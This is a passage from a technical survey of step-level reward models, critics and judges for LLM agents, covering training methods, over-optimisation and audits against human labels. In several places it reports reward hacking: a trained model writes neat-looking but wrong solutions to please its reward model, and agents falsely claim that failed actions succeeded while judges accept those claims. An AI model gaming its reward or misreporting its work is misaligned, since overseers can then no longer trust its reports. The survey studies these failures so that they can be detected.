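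The critic has to judge a command before it runs, but records of past runs show what similar commands did. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a larger model that is given each proposed command together with what followed it, and then train the small critic to match its judgements using only the earlier context. They use the larger model's judgement only if it is correct and the outcome made the model more confident in it.

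On 50 software tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 44%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the rate rose from 60% to 66%, a gain of only three tasks. The table compares three critics built on the same small model, all used with the Qwen3-Coder agent. Without a critic, that agent solved 15 tasks and failed 35. The last column applies the formula of Vasudev and colleagues to these counts.

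| Critic | Interventions | Judged beneficial | Failures rescued | Successes broken | Helps if the agent alone fails more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 23% |
| SWE-PRM, advice every five steps | 284 | 3 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 93% |
| Untrained model, checks every action | 24 | 1 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 0% |

HiSentinel intervened nearly as often as SWE-PRM but did far less harm, so the quality of the interventions mattered more than their number. The counts are small, though. If rescues and breakages were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues reused stored calculations to reduce computation, tiny numerical differences changed a few of the critic's decisions, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. They attribute the fall to those changes, but ordinary variation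 between runs could also explain it.

They also tested Gandhi and colleagues' trained critic. With it, the Qwen3-Coder agent scored 28%, one task fewer than it solved alone, and another agent scored 24%, up from 20% alone. These results are consistent with the gains on 500 tasks, because a gain of 5.6 points would be fewer than three tasks out of 50. Tests of this size can't reliably rank critics.

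Timing is a further constraint. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The typical run was beyond recovery at about step 12 but showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16, so a critic that waits for visible signs usually intervenes too late. Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps. This still leaves time to act on such tasks, but little on a question that the agent can answer in two or three steps.

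Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, the agent failed 89% of the time (p), and the critic appeared to turn 12% of failures into successes (r) and 56% of successes into failures (d). With these values, the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 they observed.

Chance affects r and d more than it affects the net gain. If an agent had an 11% chance of success on every task and ran twice without a critic, 89% of its first-run successes would become failures and 11% of its failures would become successes. The formula would correctly give a net change of zero, but the apparent breakage rate of 89% would be entirely due to chance. The pilot's 56% is therefore not evidence that the critic broke more than half of the successful runs. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how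 many successes become failures by chance.

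## Experiments in which a reward model trains the agent

A reward model that selects or criticises the agent's outputs has to run whenever the agent works. If developers use its scores to train the agent instead, training changes the agent's weights, and the agent can then work without the reward model. But the reward model's mistakes matter more in training. In selection, it only chooses among a few candidates, while training can run for hundreds of updates, each making highly scored behaviour more common, including behaviour that the reward model overrates.

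### How a score enters an update

The most direct method trains the agent to maximise the score itself. In round i of Choudhury's method, the policy π maximises

E[Q(h, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πᵢ₋₁).

The histories h come from recorded runs of the previous policy, πᵢ₋₁, and the steps y come from the policy in training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. At each history, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each step by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the shop example with β = 0.2, this raises the agent's chance of opening the product page from 50% to 82%.

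In practice, Choudhury uses online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The agent samples two candidate steps at a recorded history, the reward model scores both, and training minimises

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | h)/πᵢ₋₁(y⁺ | h)] − β log [π(y⁻ | h)/πᵢ₋₁(y⁻ | h)]),

where y⁺ is the step with the higher score. Neither step has to run in the environment. That makes this stage cheap, but nothing in it compares the scores with real outcomes.

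Other methods keep the outcome reward and add a learned score to it. Fan and colleagues add a score for the whole run to the reward before computing the advantage. The implicit-reward method of Liu, Wang and colleagues computes separate advantages for the outcome and for each step, then adds them. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same when training agents that operate desktop programs. Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only if every attempt at a task fails.

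| Method | What sets the weight on a step |
|---|---|
| Choudhury | The step score alone, through a comparison of two candidates |
| Fan and colleagues | Outcome + 0.3 × score of the run, the same for every step |
| Liu and colleagues | Outcome advantage + step advantage |
| Shang and colleagues | Outcome advantage + 0.5 × step advantage |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Outcome advantage if the attempts differ, step advantage if all fail |

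Suppose half the attempts in a group succeed, so each success has an outcome advantage of about +1. If run B's careless order has a step score one standard deviation below average, Liu and colleagues' method gives it a weight of about 1 − 1 = 0, so the order gets no credit even though the run passed. Fan and colleagues' method can lower the weight of run B as a whole, but not the weight of the order alone.

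### Three rounds on ALFWorld

Choudhury started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned ALFWorld by imitation. In each round, the agent played the training games, a reward model learned Q from those runs, and the agent then trained against the reward model. In the last column, the agent also uses best-of-16 at each step.

| Agent | Games solved, out of 134 | Success rate | With best-of-16 |
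|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 87 | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 99 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 115 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 118 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the same prompt and no training on the game, GPT-4o solved 65.7% of the games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1%. A small model trained on the game can therefore beat much larger models from 2024 that weren't. But the experiment included no agent trained directly on the outcome reward, so it doesn't show that training on step scores works better.

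Exploration seems to have limited the first round more than the reward model did. Best-of-16 with the same reward model the agent had just trained against raised the round-1 agent's success rate by more than ten points. Choudhury also repeated the first round with that reward model but changed how the agent practiced. Success peaked at 82% when half of the histories came from an expert's runs, and at 84% with a temporary instruction in the prompt to form a strategy, such as a guess about where an object might be.

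InversePRM, which learns from expert demonstrations instead of outcomes, reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. An agent that only imitated the same 10,000 demonstrations reached 63.4%. According to Choudhury, this is because an imitator struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path, while the InversePRM agent learns to correct its mistakes by practising on its own runs.

### When the learned reward rises and success falls

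In each round, the success rate rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to over-optimisation. In another run, with a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 updates, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward on validation data kept rising.

In the shop example, suppose the reward model correctly scores opening the page at 0.70 but overrates ordering without looking, at 0.80 instead of 0.40. With β = 0.2, the best policy for these scores orders without looking 62% of the time, up from 50%. The average learned reward rises from 0.75 to 0.76, but the true success rate falls from 55% to 51%.

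Measuring the success rate reveals the problem, but Choudhury notes that this is difficult at scale. An alternative is to train several reward models on different parts of the data and watch for disagreement. When Choudhury tried this, the scores from all the models kept rising. They probably made the same mistakes because they had learned from similar runs.

Choudhury suspects that too few rollouts were part of the cause. It is hard to tell how many would be enough, partly because the paper gives two different rollout counts for the main results: 10,000 per round in the set-up description and 70,000 in the comparison with InversePRM.

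Too little data can also make training erratic from the start. In another experiment with 10,000 rollouts, an agent that began at 64% fell to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then trained a separate agent with a different target for the reward model:

(1 − α)Q^π(h, y) + αA^μ(h, y), with α = 0.5.

Here μ is a reference policy that solves 65% of the games. The new agent improved steadily over 700 updates and reached 82%.

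DPO compares two steps at the same history, where A^μ equals Q^μ minus a constant. The shaping therefore amounts to averaging the agent's and the reference policy's estimated Q-values. The reference policy's estimate came from 70,000 rollouts, so the steadier run also used much more data. The agent had started by imitating the reference policy, so the two policies probably had similar values at first. More rollouts by the agent itself might have steadied training just as well.

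### A reward model that learns alongside the agent

Choudhury's reward model stays fixed within each round, so it goes out of date as the agent changes. iStar, the method of Liu and colleagues, updates both the agent and the reward model throughout training. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the implicit reward model learns from pairs in which one attempt had a better outcome than the other. iStar computes the step advantages by standardising the implicit rewards over all the steps in the eight attempts.

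Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as an image. They combined iStar with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others. The table gives success rates for 7-billion-parameter models, with the spread over three training runs.

| Training | Reward | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
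| None | None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| PPO | Outcome | 78.2 ± 4.5 | Not tested |
| GRPO | Outcome | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | Outcome | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | Outcome and implicit reward for each token | 81.5 ± 1.8 | Not tested |
| GiGPO | Outcome, with comparisons between steps from identical states | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | Outcome and implicit reward for each step | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

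Adding iStar to RLOO improved results by 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban, both large gains compared with the spread between runs. The combination's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is only 2.4 points, which could be chance. GiGPO uses no learned reward model, but it needs different attempts to pass through exactly the same state, which happens in a small shop simulator but rarely in open conversation.

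iStar's reward model learns only from outcomes, so it has no information that RLOO lacks. The gain therefore fits the conclusion of Jia and colleagues that practical gaps between step and outcome supervision probably come from the algorithms.

The evidence on stability is mixed. The table reports the best validation scores, so it can't show a later decline. Liu and colleagues found that in longer training, RLOO and GiGPO became less stable and sometimes got worse, while iStar kept improving. On WebShop, iStar reached RLOO's score in 105 updates, about half as many as RLOO needed. However, iStar's final results varied more between runs than RLOO's on both benchmarks, though three runs are too few to measure this variation well.

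Results also depend on how developers add the step rewards. In single training runs on WebShop, RLOO alone reached 76.6%. Adding the implicit rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and scoring every token instead of every step gave 82.0%. The full method, which computes separate advantages for the outcome and the steps, reached 89.1% with a weight of 1 on the step advantage, but only 79.7% with a weight of 0.5 and 78.1% with a weight of 2. Most of the gain therefore depended on choosing the right weight.

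Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal. On the hard situations, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. These are gains of about 2% and 7%, not the "up to 14% and 48%" that the paper reports. Because GPT-4o assigns the scores, even these small gains may partly reflect GPT-4o's biases as a rater.

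### Scores and critiques of whole runs

Fan and colleagues tested three ways of using Agent-RRM, the reward model that writes a critique of a run and then a score. All three use agents based on Qwen3-8B:

- Reagent-C doesn't train the agent. The agent answers once, reads the critique and answers again.
- Reagent-R adds 0.3 times the score to the reward for a right answer and trains with GRPO.
- Reagent-U trains on first answers and on answers revised after a critique. It compares both kinds in one group and uses the same combined reward. After training, the agent works without critiques.

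The trained agents first learned by imitating 55,600 successful runs. The "outcome only" column gives results for an agent with the same imitation training but no reward model.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Outcome only | Reagent-C | Reagent-R | Reagent-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text questions | 21.4 | 34.0 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| WebWalkerQA | 29.0 | 43.5 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
| xbench | 9.0 | 32.0 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
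| Bamboogle | 53.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 43.4 | 52.3 | 49.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |

Adding the score to the outcome reward raised the average by 3.6 points and helped on every benchmark except GSM8K. Some individual gains are uncertain because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0 and 53.3 is one problem. The consistent direction across 11 benchmarks is stronger evidence.

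Giving the agent critiques without training it improved its results on all 12 benchmarks. Critiques helped more than outcome training did on the mathematics tests, but much less on tasks that require searching the web. A critique can point out a faulty calculation, but the agent still has to know how to search.

Reagent-U averaged 2.2 points more than Reagent-R. Fan and colleagues attribute the gain to the critiques, which give the agent more specific guidance than a number. But Reagent-U also samples two answers for each one that Reagent-R samples, so its groups are twice as large. Training Reagent-R with twice as many answers would show how much of the gain comes from the larger groups.

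If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a weight of 0.3 ensures that a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. Fan and colleagues tried several weights on AIME 2024 and xbench, and results were best between 0.2 and 0.4. They declined slightly at 0.5, perhaps because a higher weight makes the agent favour steps that look good over finishing the task.

### Agents that operate desktop programs

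In October 2026, Shang and colleagues applied step scores to agents that work through screenshots. Their scorer is Qwen3.6, a general 27-billion-parameter model guided by a series of prompts instead of special training. It divides a finished run into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal, then labels each action by whether it worked and how much it helped. A fixed table converts the labels into a score: 1.0 for a decisive action that worked, 0.8 for an efficient and useful one, 0.2 for a redundant one and 0 for a harmful one. The model also scores each group in the same way, then revises those scores based on the whole run.

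The step reward is

action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score).

For example, an efficient click in a redundant group gets 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.22. A click that does exactly what the agent intended can therefore earn little if that part of the work was unnecessary.

The 7-billion-parameter agent was trained on 75 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark whose scripts check the final state of real desktop programs. It was evaluated on 140 tasks in a browser, a presentation program and a spreadsheet. SeekJudge is another step-scoring method. The last column covers the 65 tasks kept out of training.

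| Training | All tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 ± 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Outcome only | 30.4 ± 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Outcome and SeekJudge step scores | 31.4 ± 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Outcome and grouped step scores | 34.5 ± 5.7 | 9.2 |

The grouped step scores added 4.1 points to outcome training, but this is about one standard error. Each average covers three tests of the same trained agent, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. On held-out tasks, the lead is about two tasks.

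Less accurate step scores seemed not to help, or even to hurt. With the full method, the scorer's agreement with human labels was 81.2%, and the agent solved 43.3% of the presentation tasks. When the scorer treated the whole run as one group, agreement fell to 75.4% and the agent solved 41.6%, the same as with outcomes alone. With fixed windows of five screenshots, agreement fell to 73.4% and the agent solved 38.1%. These differences are again within the noise of 47 tasks, but their order would fit the idea that step scores have to reach a certain accuracy before they help.

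Scoring every step slowed collection from 92 runs per hour to 60 when sampling had to wait for the scores. Scoring finished runs in the background while new ones started raised the rate to 88.

### Collapse without a learned reward model

Outcome rewards don't guarantee stable training either. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small agents on rewards that came directly from the environment. On a gambling task and on Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. On the gambling task, the agents reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases, a pattern the paper calls the "Echo Trap". Since the rewards didn't come from a learned model, the collapse was not caused by over-optimising one.

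When Wang, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at update 40, an early warning of the collapse in average reward at update 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the updates usually came too late to serve as a warning, because agents rarely recovered after them.

PPO trains the agent alongside a value model that estimates the expected reward at each point in a run, so its results offer some evidence on learned step scores. On the gambling task and Sokoban, PPO collapsed later than GRPO, which has no value model. On FrozenLake, where moves often go wrong by chance, GRPO was more stable. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness made values hard to estimate. If so, learned step scores may be least reliable in unpredictable environments, where outcome rewards are also noisiest.

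The main remedy was to train only on tasks where the agent's attempts received very different rewards. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. Filtering helped less with GRPO.

In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a collapse that is harder to notice. The agent's thoughts still vary from one attempt to the next, but they no longer depend on the situation. A shopping agent might write several versions of "I should compare the options carefully" on every page, whatever the page shows. To detect this, they calculate how likely the model would be to write a given thought in each of, say, 64 situations, including the one it came from. If the thought responds to its own situation, it should be most likely there. If it is a template, that situation will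 rank first only about one time in 64.

Measures of this kind predicted final performance better than entropy, the usual measure of variety. The best had only a moderate correlation with performance, 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The measure can therefore serve as a warning sign, but it can't replace testing the agent.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the problem to tasks on which all attempts get nearly the same reward. The update then consists mostly of the penalty for moving away from the reference model and a bonus for varied output, neither of which depends on the task. Dropping tasks with little variation in reward made the agents' thoughts more specific and improved their results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

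Step scores can also break such ties, but if they come from a noisy reward model, the noise can let a task pass this filter.

### The case for outcome checks alone

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made an influential case against process reward models. They trained a language model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, using rules that checked its final answers and their format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. They had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

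- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to scale up.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

They accepted that such models rank finished answers and guide a search well, but concluded that the benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

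The first objection is weaker for agents, because the agent's loop already divides a run into steps. Methods that estimate Q or learn implicit rewards from outcomes partly answer the second, since they don't need anyone to decide whether a step is correct. The third still applies. Choudhury's agent over-optimised a learned reward within a few hundred updates, and the remedy was to collect new runs and retrain. Liu and colleagues retrain at every update and report that this adds relatively little computing time, because running the agent takes up most of the total.

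*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) later described a similar approach for agents. DeepSeek trained its model on reasoning and agent tasks with rule-based outcome rewards, along with terms for length and consistent language. It used a generative reward model for general tasks, where rules can't check the answer.

The experiments with learned scores also show how well outcome rewards work on their own. For comparison, the table includes Xu and colleagues' fixed checks of intermediate work.

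| Experiment | Before | Outcome reward | Outcome and other scores | Share of the gain from outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, VisualSokoban | 14.1 | 86.3 | 91.7 | 93% |
| Liu and colleagues, WebShop | 21.5 | 77.4 | 86.5 | 86% |
| Xu and colleagues, HotpotQA | 46.78 | 57.73 | 60.18 | 82% |
| Shang and colleagues, OSWorld | 22.6 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 66% |
| Fan and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | 43.40 | 52.28 | 58.13 | 60% |

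In the last row, the gain from outcome rewards includes the gain from earlier imitation training. In all five experiments, most of the improvement came without step or trajectory scores, so a developer with a good outcome check should probably start with that check. In some cases, adding these scores still removed a large share of the remaining failures, such as about 40% on WebShop.

However, all of these tasks had a reliable way to check the final answer. The results of outcome training depend on the quality of that check, and an agent can also learn to exploit gaps in it.

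### Remedies for over-optimisation

The most common precaution is a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier one. In the shop, this penalty makes the agent respond less to every score, right or wrong. The agent's true success rate is 55% before training, and the table gives the rate after one round.

| Penalty | Accurate scores | Careless order overrated at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, β = 0.2 | 65% | 51% |
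| Strong, β = 1 | 57% | 54% |

A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model limits the damage from a bad score but also gives up most of the gain from a good one. Choudhury used such a penalty throughout, but it did not prevent the fall from 82% to 70%. Liu and colleagues left it out because an agent may need to behave very differently from the model it started as. *RAGEN-2* gives another reason for caution, since the penalty can dominate training when rewards barely vary.

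Retraining the reward model corrects mistakes that the penalty only limits. In the shop, the misled agent orders without looking 62% of the time, and only 40% of those orders succeed. A reward model trained on these runs would learn the correct score. With β = 0.2, another round would raise the true success rate from 51% to 62%. Choudhury's results fit this pattern, because success levelled off in the first two rounds and rose again after retraining. iStar retrains at every update, but Liu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a frozen reward model, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from retraining.

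Another option is to use step scores only when every attempt fails, as Agrawal and colleagues do with a gate. Their test is the clearest of any remedy, but it covers only mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the gate and with two ways of using the step scores. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Use of step scores | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
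|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Added up from each step onwards and compared within the group | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Standard GRPO, which rewards only outcomes, averaged 24.8%. The two versions with the gate scored higher, while the two without it scored lower. Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain of about 20% for the full method, VeriGate, but this is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, VeriGate gained 3.0 over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO, an improved outcome-only method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%.

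They also detected over-optimisation better than Choudhury's ensemble did, by scoring answers to hard problems with both the reward model used in training and a second one trained on different data.

| Training | Score from the reward model used in training | Score from the other reward model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores as the reward | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

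The first model had learned to write neatly numbered solutions that its own reward model scored highly and the other did not. One solution, to a problem about circles inside squares, gave its steps in order but contained a basic error and reached the wrong answer. The large gap between the two scores reveals the problem without any reference answers. A developer could run the same check on an agent, using two reward models trained on different kinds of labels, such as rollouts and human judgements.

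VeriGate's scores were much closer together, and the second reward model gave it higher marks, which may mean that its reasoning was better. But it solved no more of these hard problems than the other model.

The gate relies on step scores for tasks that the agent always fails, but reward models tend to be least accurate on hard tasks. Agrawal and colleagues found that their reward model gave low scores to many correct solutions on the hardest of three problem sets. For an agent that fails most of its tasks, the gate would usually be open, and training would depend largely on scores that may be wrong.

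## Audits of reward models against human judgement

In an audit, people label a set of steps or whole runs, the reward model labels the same ones, and the auditor counts how often the two agree. This tests the reward model's judgements directly. An agent's success rate is only an indirect test, because it also depends on the agent, the task and the method of search or training.

### What the percentages measure

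Suppose people review 1,000 steps taken by shopping agents and label 900 as good and 100 as bad. A reward model then judges the same steps.

| Human label | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Bad | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model agrees with people on 920 steps, so its accuracy is 92%. Auditors also use four other measures:

- Precision is the share of accepted steps that are good: 880/940 = 94%.
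- Recall is the share of good steps that the model accepts: 880/900 = 98%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of rejected steps that are bad: 40/60 = 67%.
- Specificity is the share of bad steps that the model rejects: 40/100 = 40%.

This model misses 60 of the 100 bad steps. Its accuracy doesn't reflect this because most steps are good and easy to recognise. A model that accepted every step would be 90% accurate and find no errors.

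Some audits treat errors as the positive class. The model's precision is then 67% and its recall 40%, which gives an F1 score of 50%. If good steps are the positive class instead, the same model's F1 score is 96%.

Precision and NPV also depend on the mix of good and bad steps. If the model had the same recall and specificity on 500 of each, its precision would fall to 62% and its accuracy to 69%, while its NPV would rise to 95%. Scores from benchmarks with different mixes are therefore hard to compare.

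### Whole runs on the web

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six experts labelled whether each run succeeded, risked unwanted side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second expert also labelled a subset of the runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision in predicting success. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. If a developer trained an agent to imitate the runs that this judge accepted, about three in ten examples would be failures.

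The benchmarks' own outcome checks had higher precision, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one case, an agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the check failed the run because it accepted only the name by itself. The table shows the effect on measured success rates in WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Outcome checks |
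|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent, and the checks were too strict. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. These errors also affect training, because many step-level reward models learn from outcome checks and reproduce their mistakes.

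Judges often accepted the agent's own account of its work. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge counted this as a purchase. Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

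### Key steps in desktop software

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, covers whole runs and single steps. Its runs come from seven agents working in 10 categories of desktop software. People labelled 272 runs (139 successful) and 346 key steps (182 good and 164 bad).

The annotators chose these steps because they were hard to judge. A key good step helps a great deal but isn't an obvious choice, while a key bad step looks reasonable and does serious damage. The scores therefore measure how well models judge difficult steps, not how often they are right across an ordinary run.

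The benchmark defines a good step as one that raises the chance of success once its result is known. Taken literally, this definition would count run B's careless order as a good step because it happened to produce the right mug. The problem is smaller in desktop software, where a click usually has a predictable effect.

The original audit tested seven models with two prompts for each task. The table gives each model's accuracy with its better prompt. A model that accepted everything would score 51% on whole runs and 53% on key steps.

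| Model | Whole runs | Key steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 82.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75.4% | 64.0% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 73.2% | 61.6% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 69.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| SE-WSM-7B | 54.8% | 54.9% |

Six of the seven models were better at judging whole runs than key steps, by 6 to 16 points. Part of the gap may come from the selection of deceptive steps. SE-WSM, the only model trained specifically to judge computer use, did little better than accepting everything. Its training runs covered only 43 tasks in Chrome.

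Shang and colleagues later tested newer models on the same key steps, along with their own scorer, which judges steps in subgoal groups.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, lenient prompt | 67.3% | 95.1% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5, lenient prompt | 77.7% | 92.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5, strict prompt | 74.9% | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, grouped scoring | 81.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% |

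With the lenient prompt, the model sees the run only up to the current step. With the strict prompt, it sees the whole run and must also identify redundant steps and the first error. Switching prompts changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than three points but changed the kind of mistake it made. It missed 38% of the bad steps with the lenient prompt and rejected 35% of the good ones with the strict prompt.

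With grouped scoring, Qwen3.6-27B rejected 120 of the 164 bad steps, up from 60, but it also wrongly rejected 12 more good steps. This improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over GPT-5 is less certain because it is only 12 steps out of 346.

Letting the model abstain can also improve reliability. *CUARewardBench* tests an ensemble that combines two models and two prompts into three judgements and gives a verdict only when all three agree. On whole runs, its precision was 89.8% and its negative predictive value was 93.3%. On key steps, these were 81.7% and 85.1%. But these figures imply that it gave a verdict on only about 65% of the runs and 45% of the steps. It identified about 40 of the 164 bad steps.

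The audit also traced the causes of 53 wrong verdicts that GLM-4.5V gave on whole runs. In 19 cases the model reasoned badly from correct observations, and in 16 it misread a screenshot. One task, to compress an image to under 600 KB, was impossible to judge because no screenshot showed the file size.

### Audits that label every step

*SeekJudge* (2026) introduces CUAStepBench, which has human labels for every step of runs on 278 tasks in 177 applications, and a verdict on each whole run. The benchmark keeps the tasks on which the paper's own judging system had low confidence, so it is again harder than ordinary work and may put that system at a disadvantage against others.

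| Judge | F1, whole runs | F1, finding wrong steps | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with two larger models | 74.9 | 45.7 | 43.0% |
| SeekJudge-9B, trained for the task | 74.2 | 38.0 | 33.1% |
| SeekJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3 | 27.3 | 20.4% |

The three judges have similar scores on whole runs but very different scores on steps, and even the best finds fewer than half of the errors. The two F1 columns exaggerate how much worse the judges do on steps than on runs, because successful runs are much more common than wrong steps. A judge that accepted every run would have an F1 score of 67 if half the runs had succeeded, while a judge that flagged every step would score only 18 if one step in ten were wrong.

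Shang and colleagues report an F1 score of 40.1 for wrong steps, the best in their comparison, though lower than the 45.7 in the first row above. Their method found 57.0% of the wrong steps, compared with 30.8% for SeekJudge with the same Qwen3.6-27B model, but its precision was 30.9% instead of 44.0%. In a sample with 100 wrong steps, it would find 57 and raise about 127 false alarms, while SeekJudge would find 31 and raise about 39. Their method might suit a developer who reviews the flagged steps by hand, and SeekJudge might suit a system that interrupts the agent.

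*AgentProcessBench* covers agents that use tools such as search engines, command lines and customer databases. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, and people labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). The neutral label is for reasonable exploration that yields little. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake.

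Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. When a second group relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of the steps.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps, almost as often as the second group of people did. But it identified the first harmful step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of the runs. Under the labelling rule, a judge that detects a failure late still gets many of the later steps right, so step accuracy is a poor measure of whether it could warn the agent in time.

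About 63% of the steps in *AgentProcessBench* are helpful, by the benchmark's own counts. A judge that marked every step as helpful would have scored higher than most of the 11 Qwen and Llama models tested. The judges that the paper examines in detail also lean towards approval, and they have the most trouble with neutral steps.

Judges that were better at labelling steps also tended to be better at predicting whether a run would pass, with a correlation of 0.81 across models. However, some models with similar accuracy on final results differed widely in their accuracy on steps. Training one model with reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled runs raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

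### Choosing between two tool calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill. Each of its 984 cases gives the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong, so guessing scores 50%. Some wrong actions come from a model that departed from a known solution for one step. Others come from complete failed runs, and a language model located the first error in each run and wrote a correction.

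The labels rely much less on human judgement than the other benchmarks' labels do. Three language models voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better, and people reviewed some of the cases where the models disagreed. In a sample of 100 verified cases, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO, 4 billion parameters | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
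| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| WebShepherd | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

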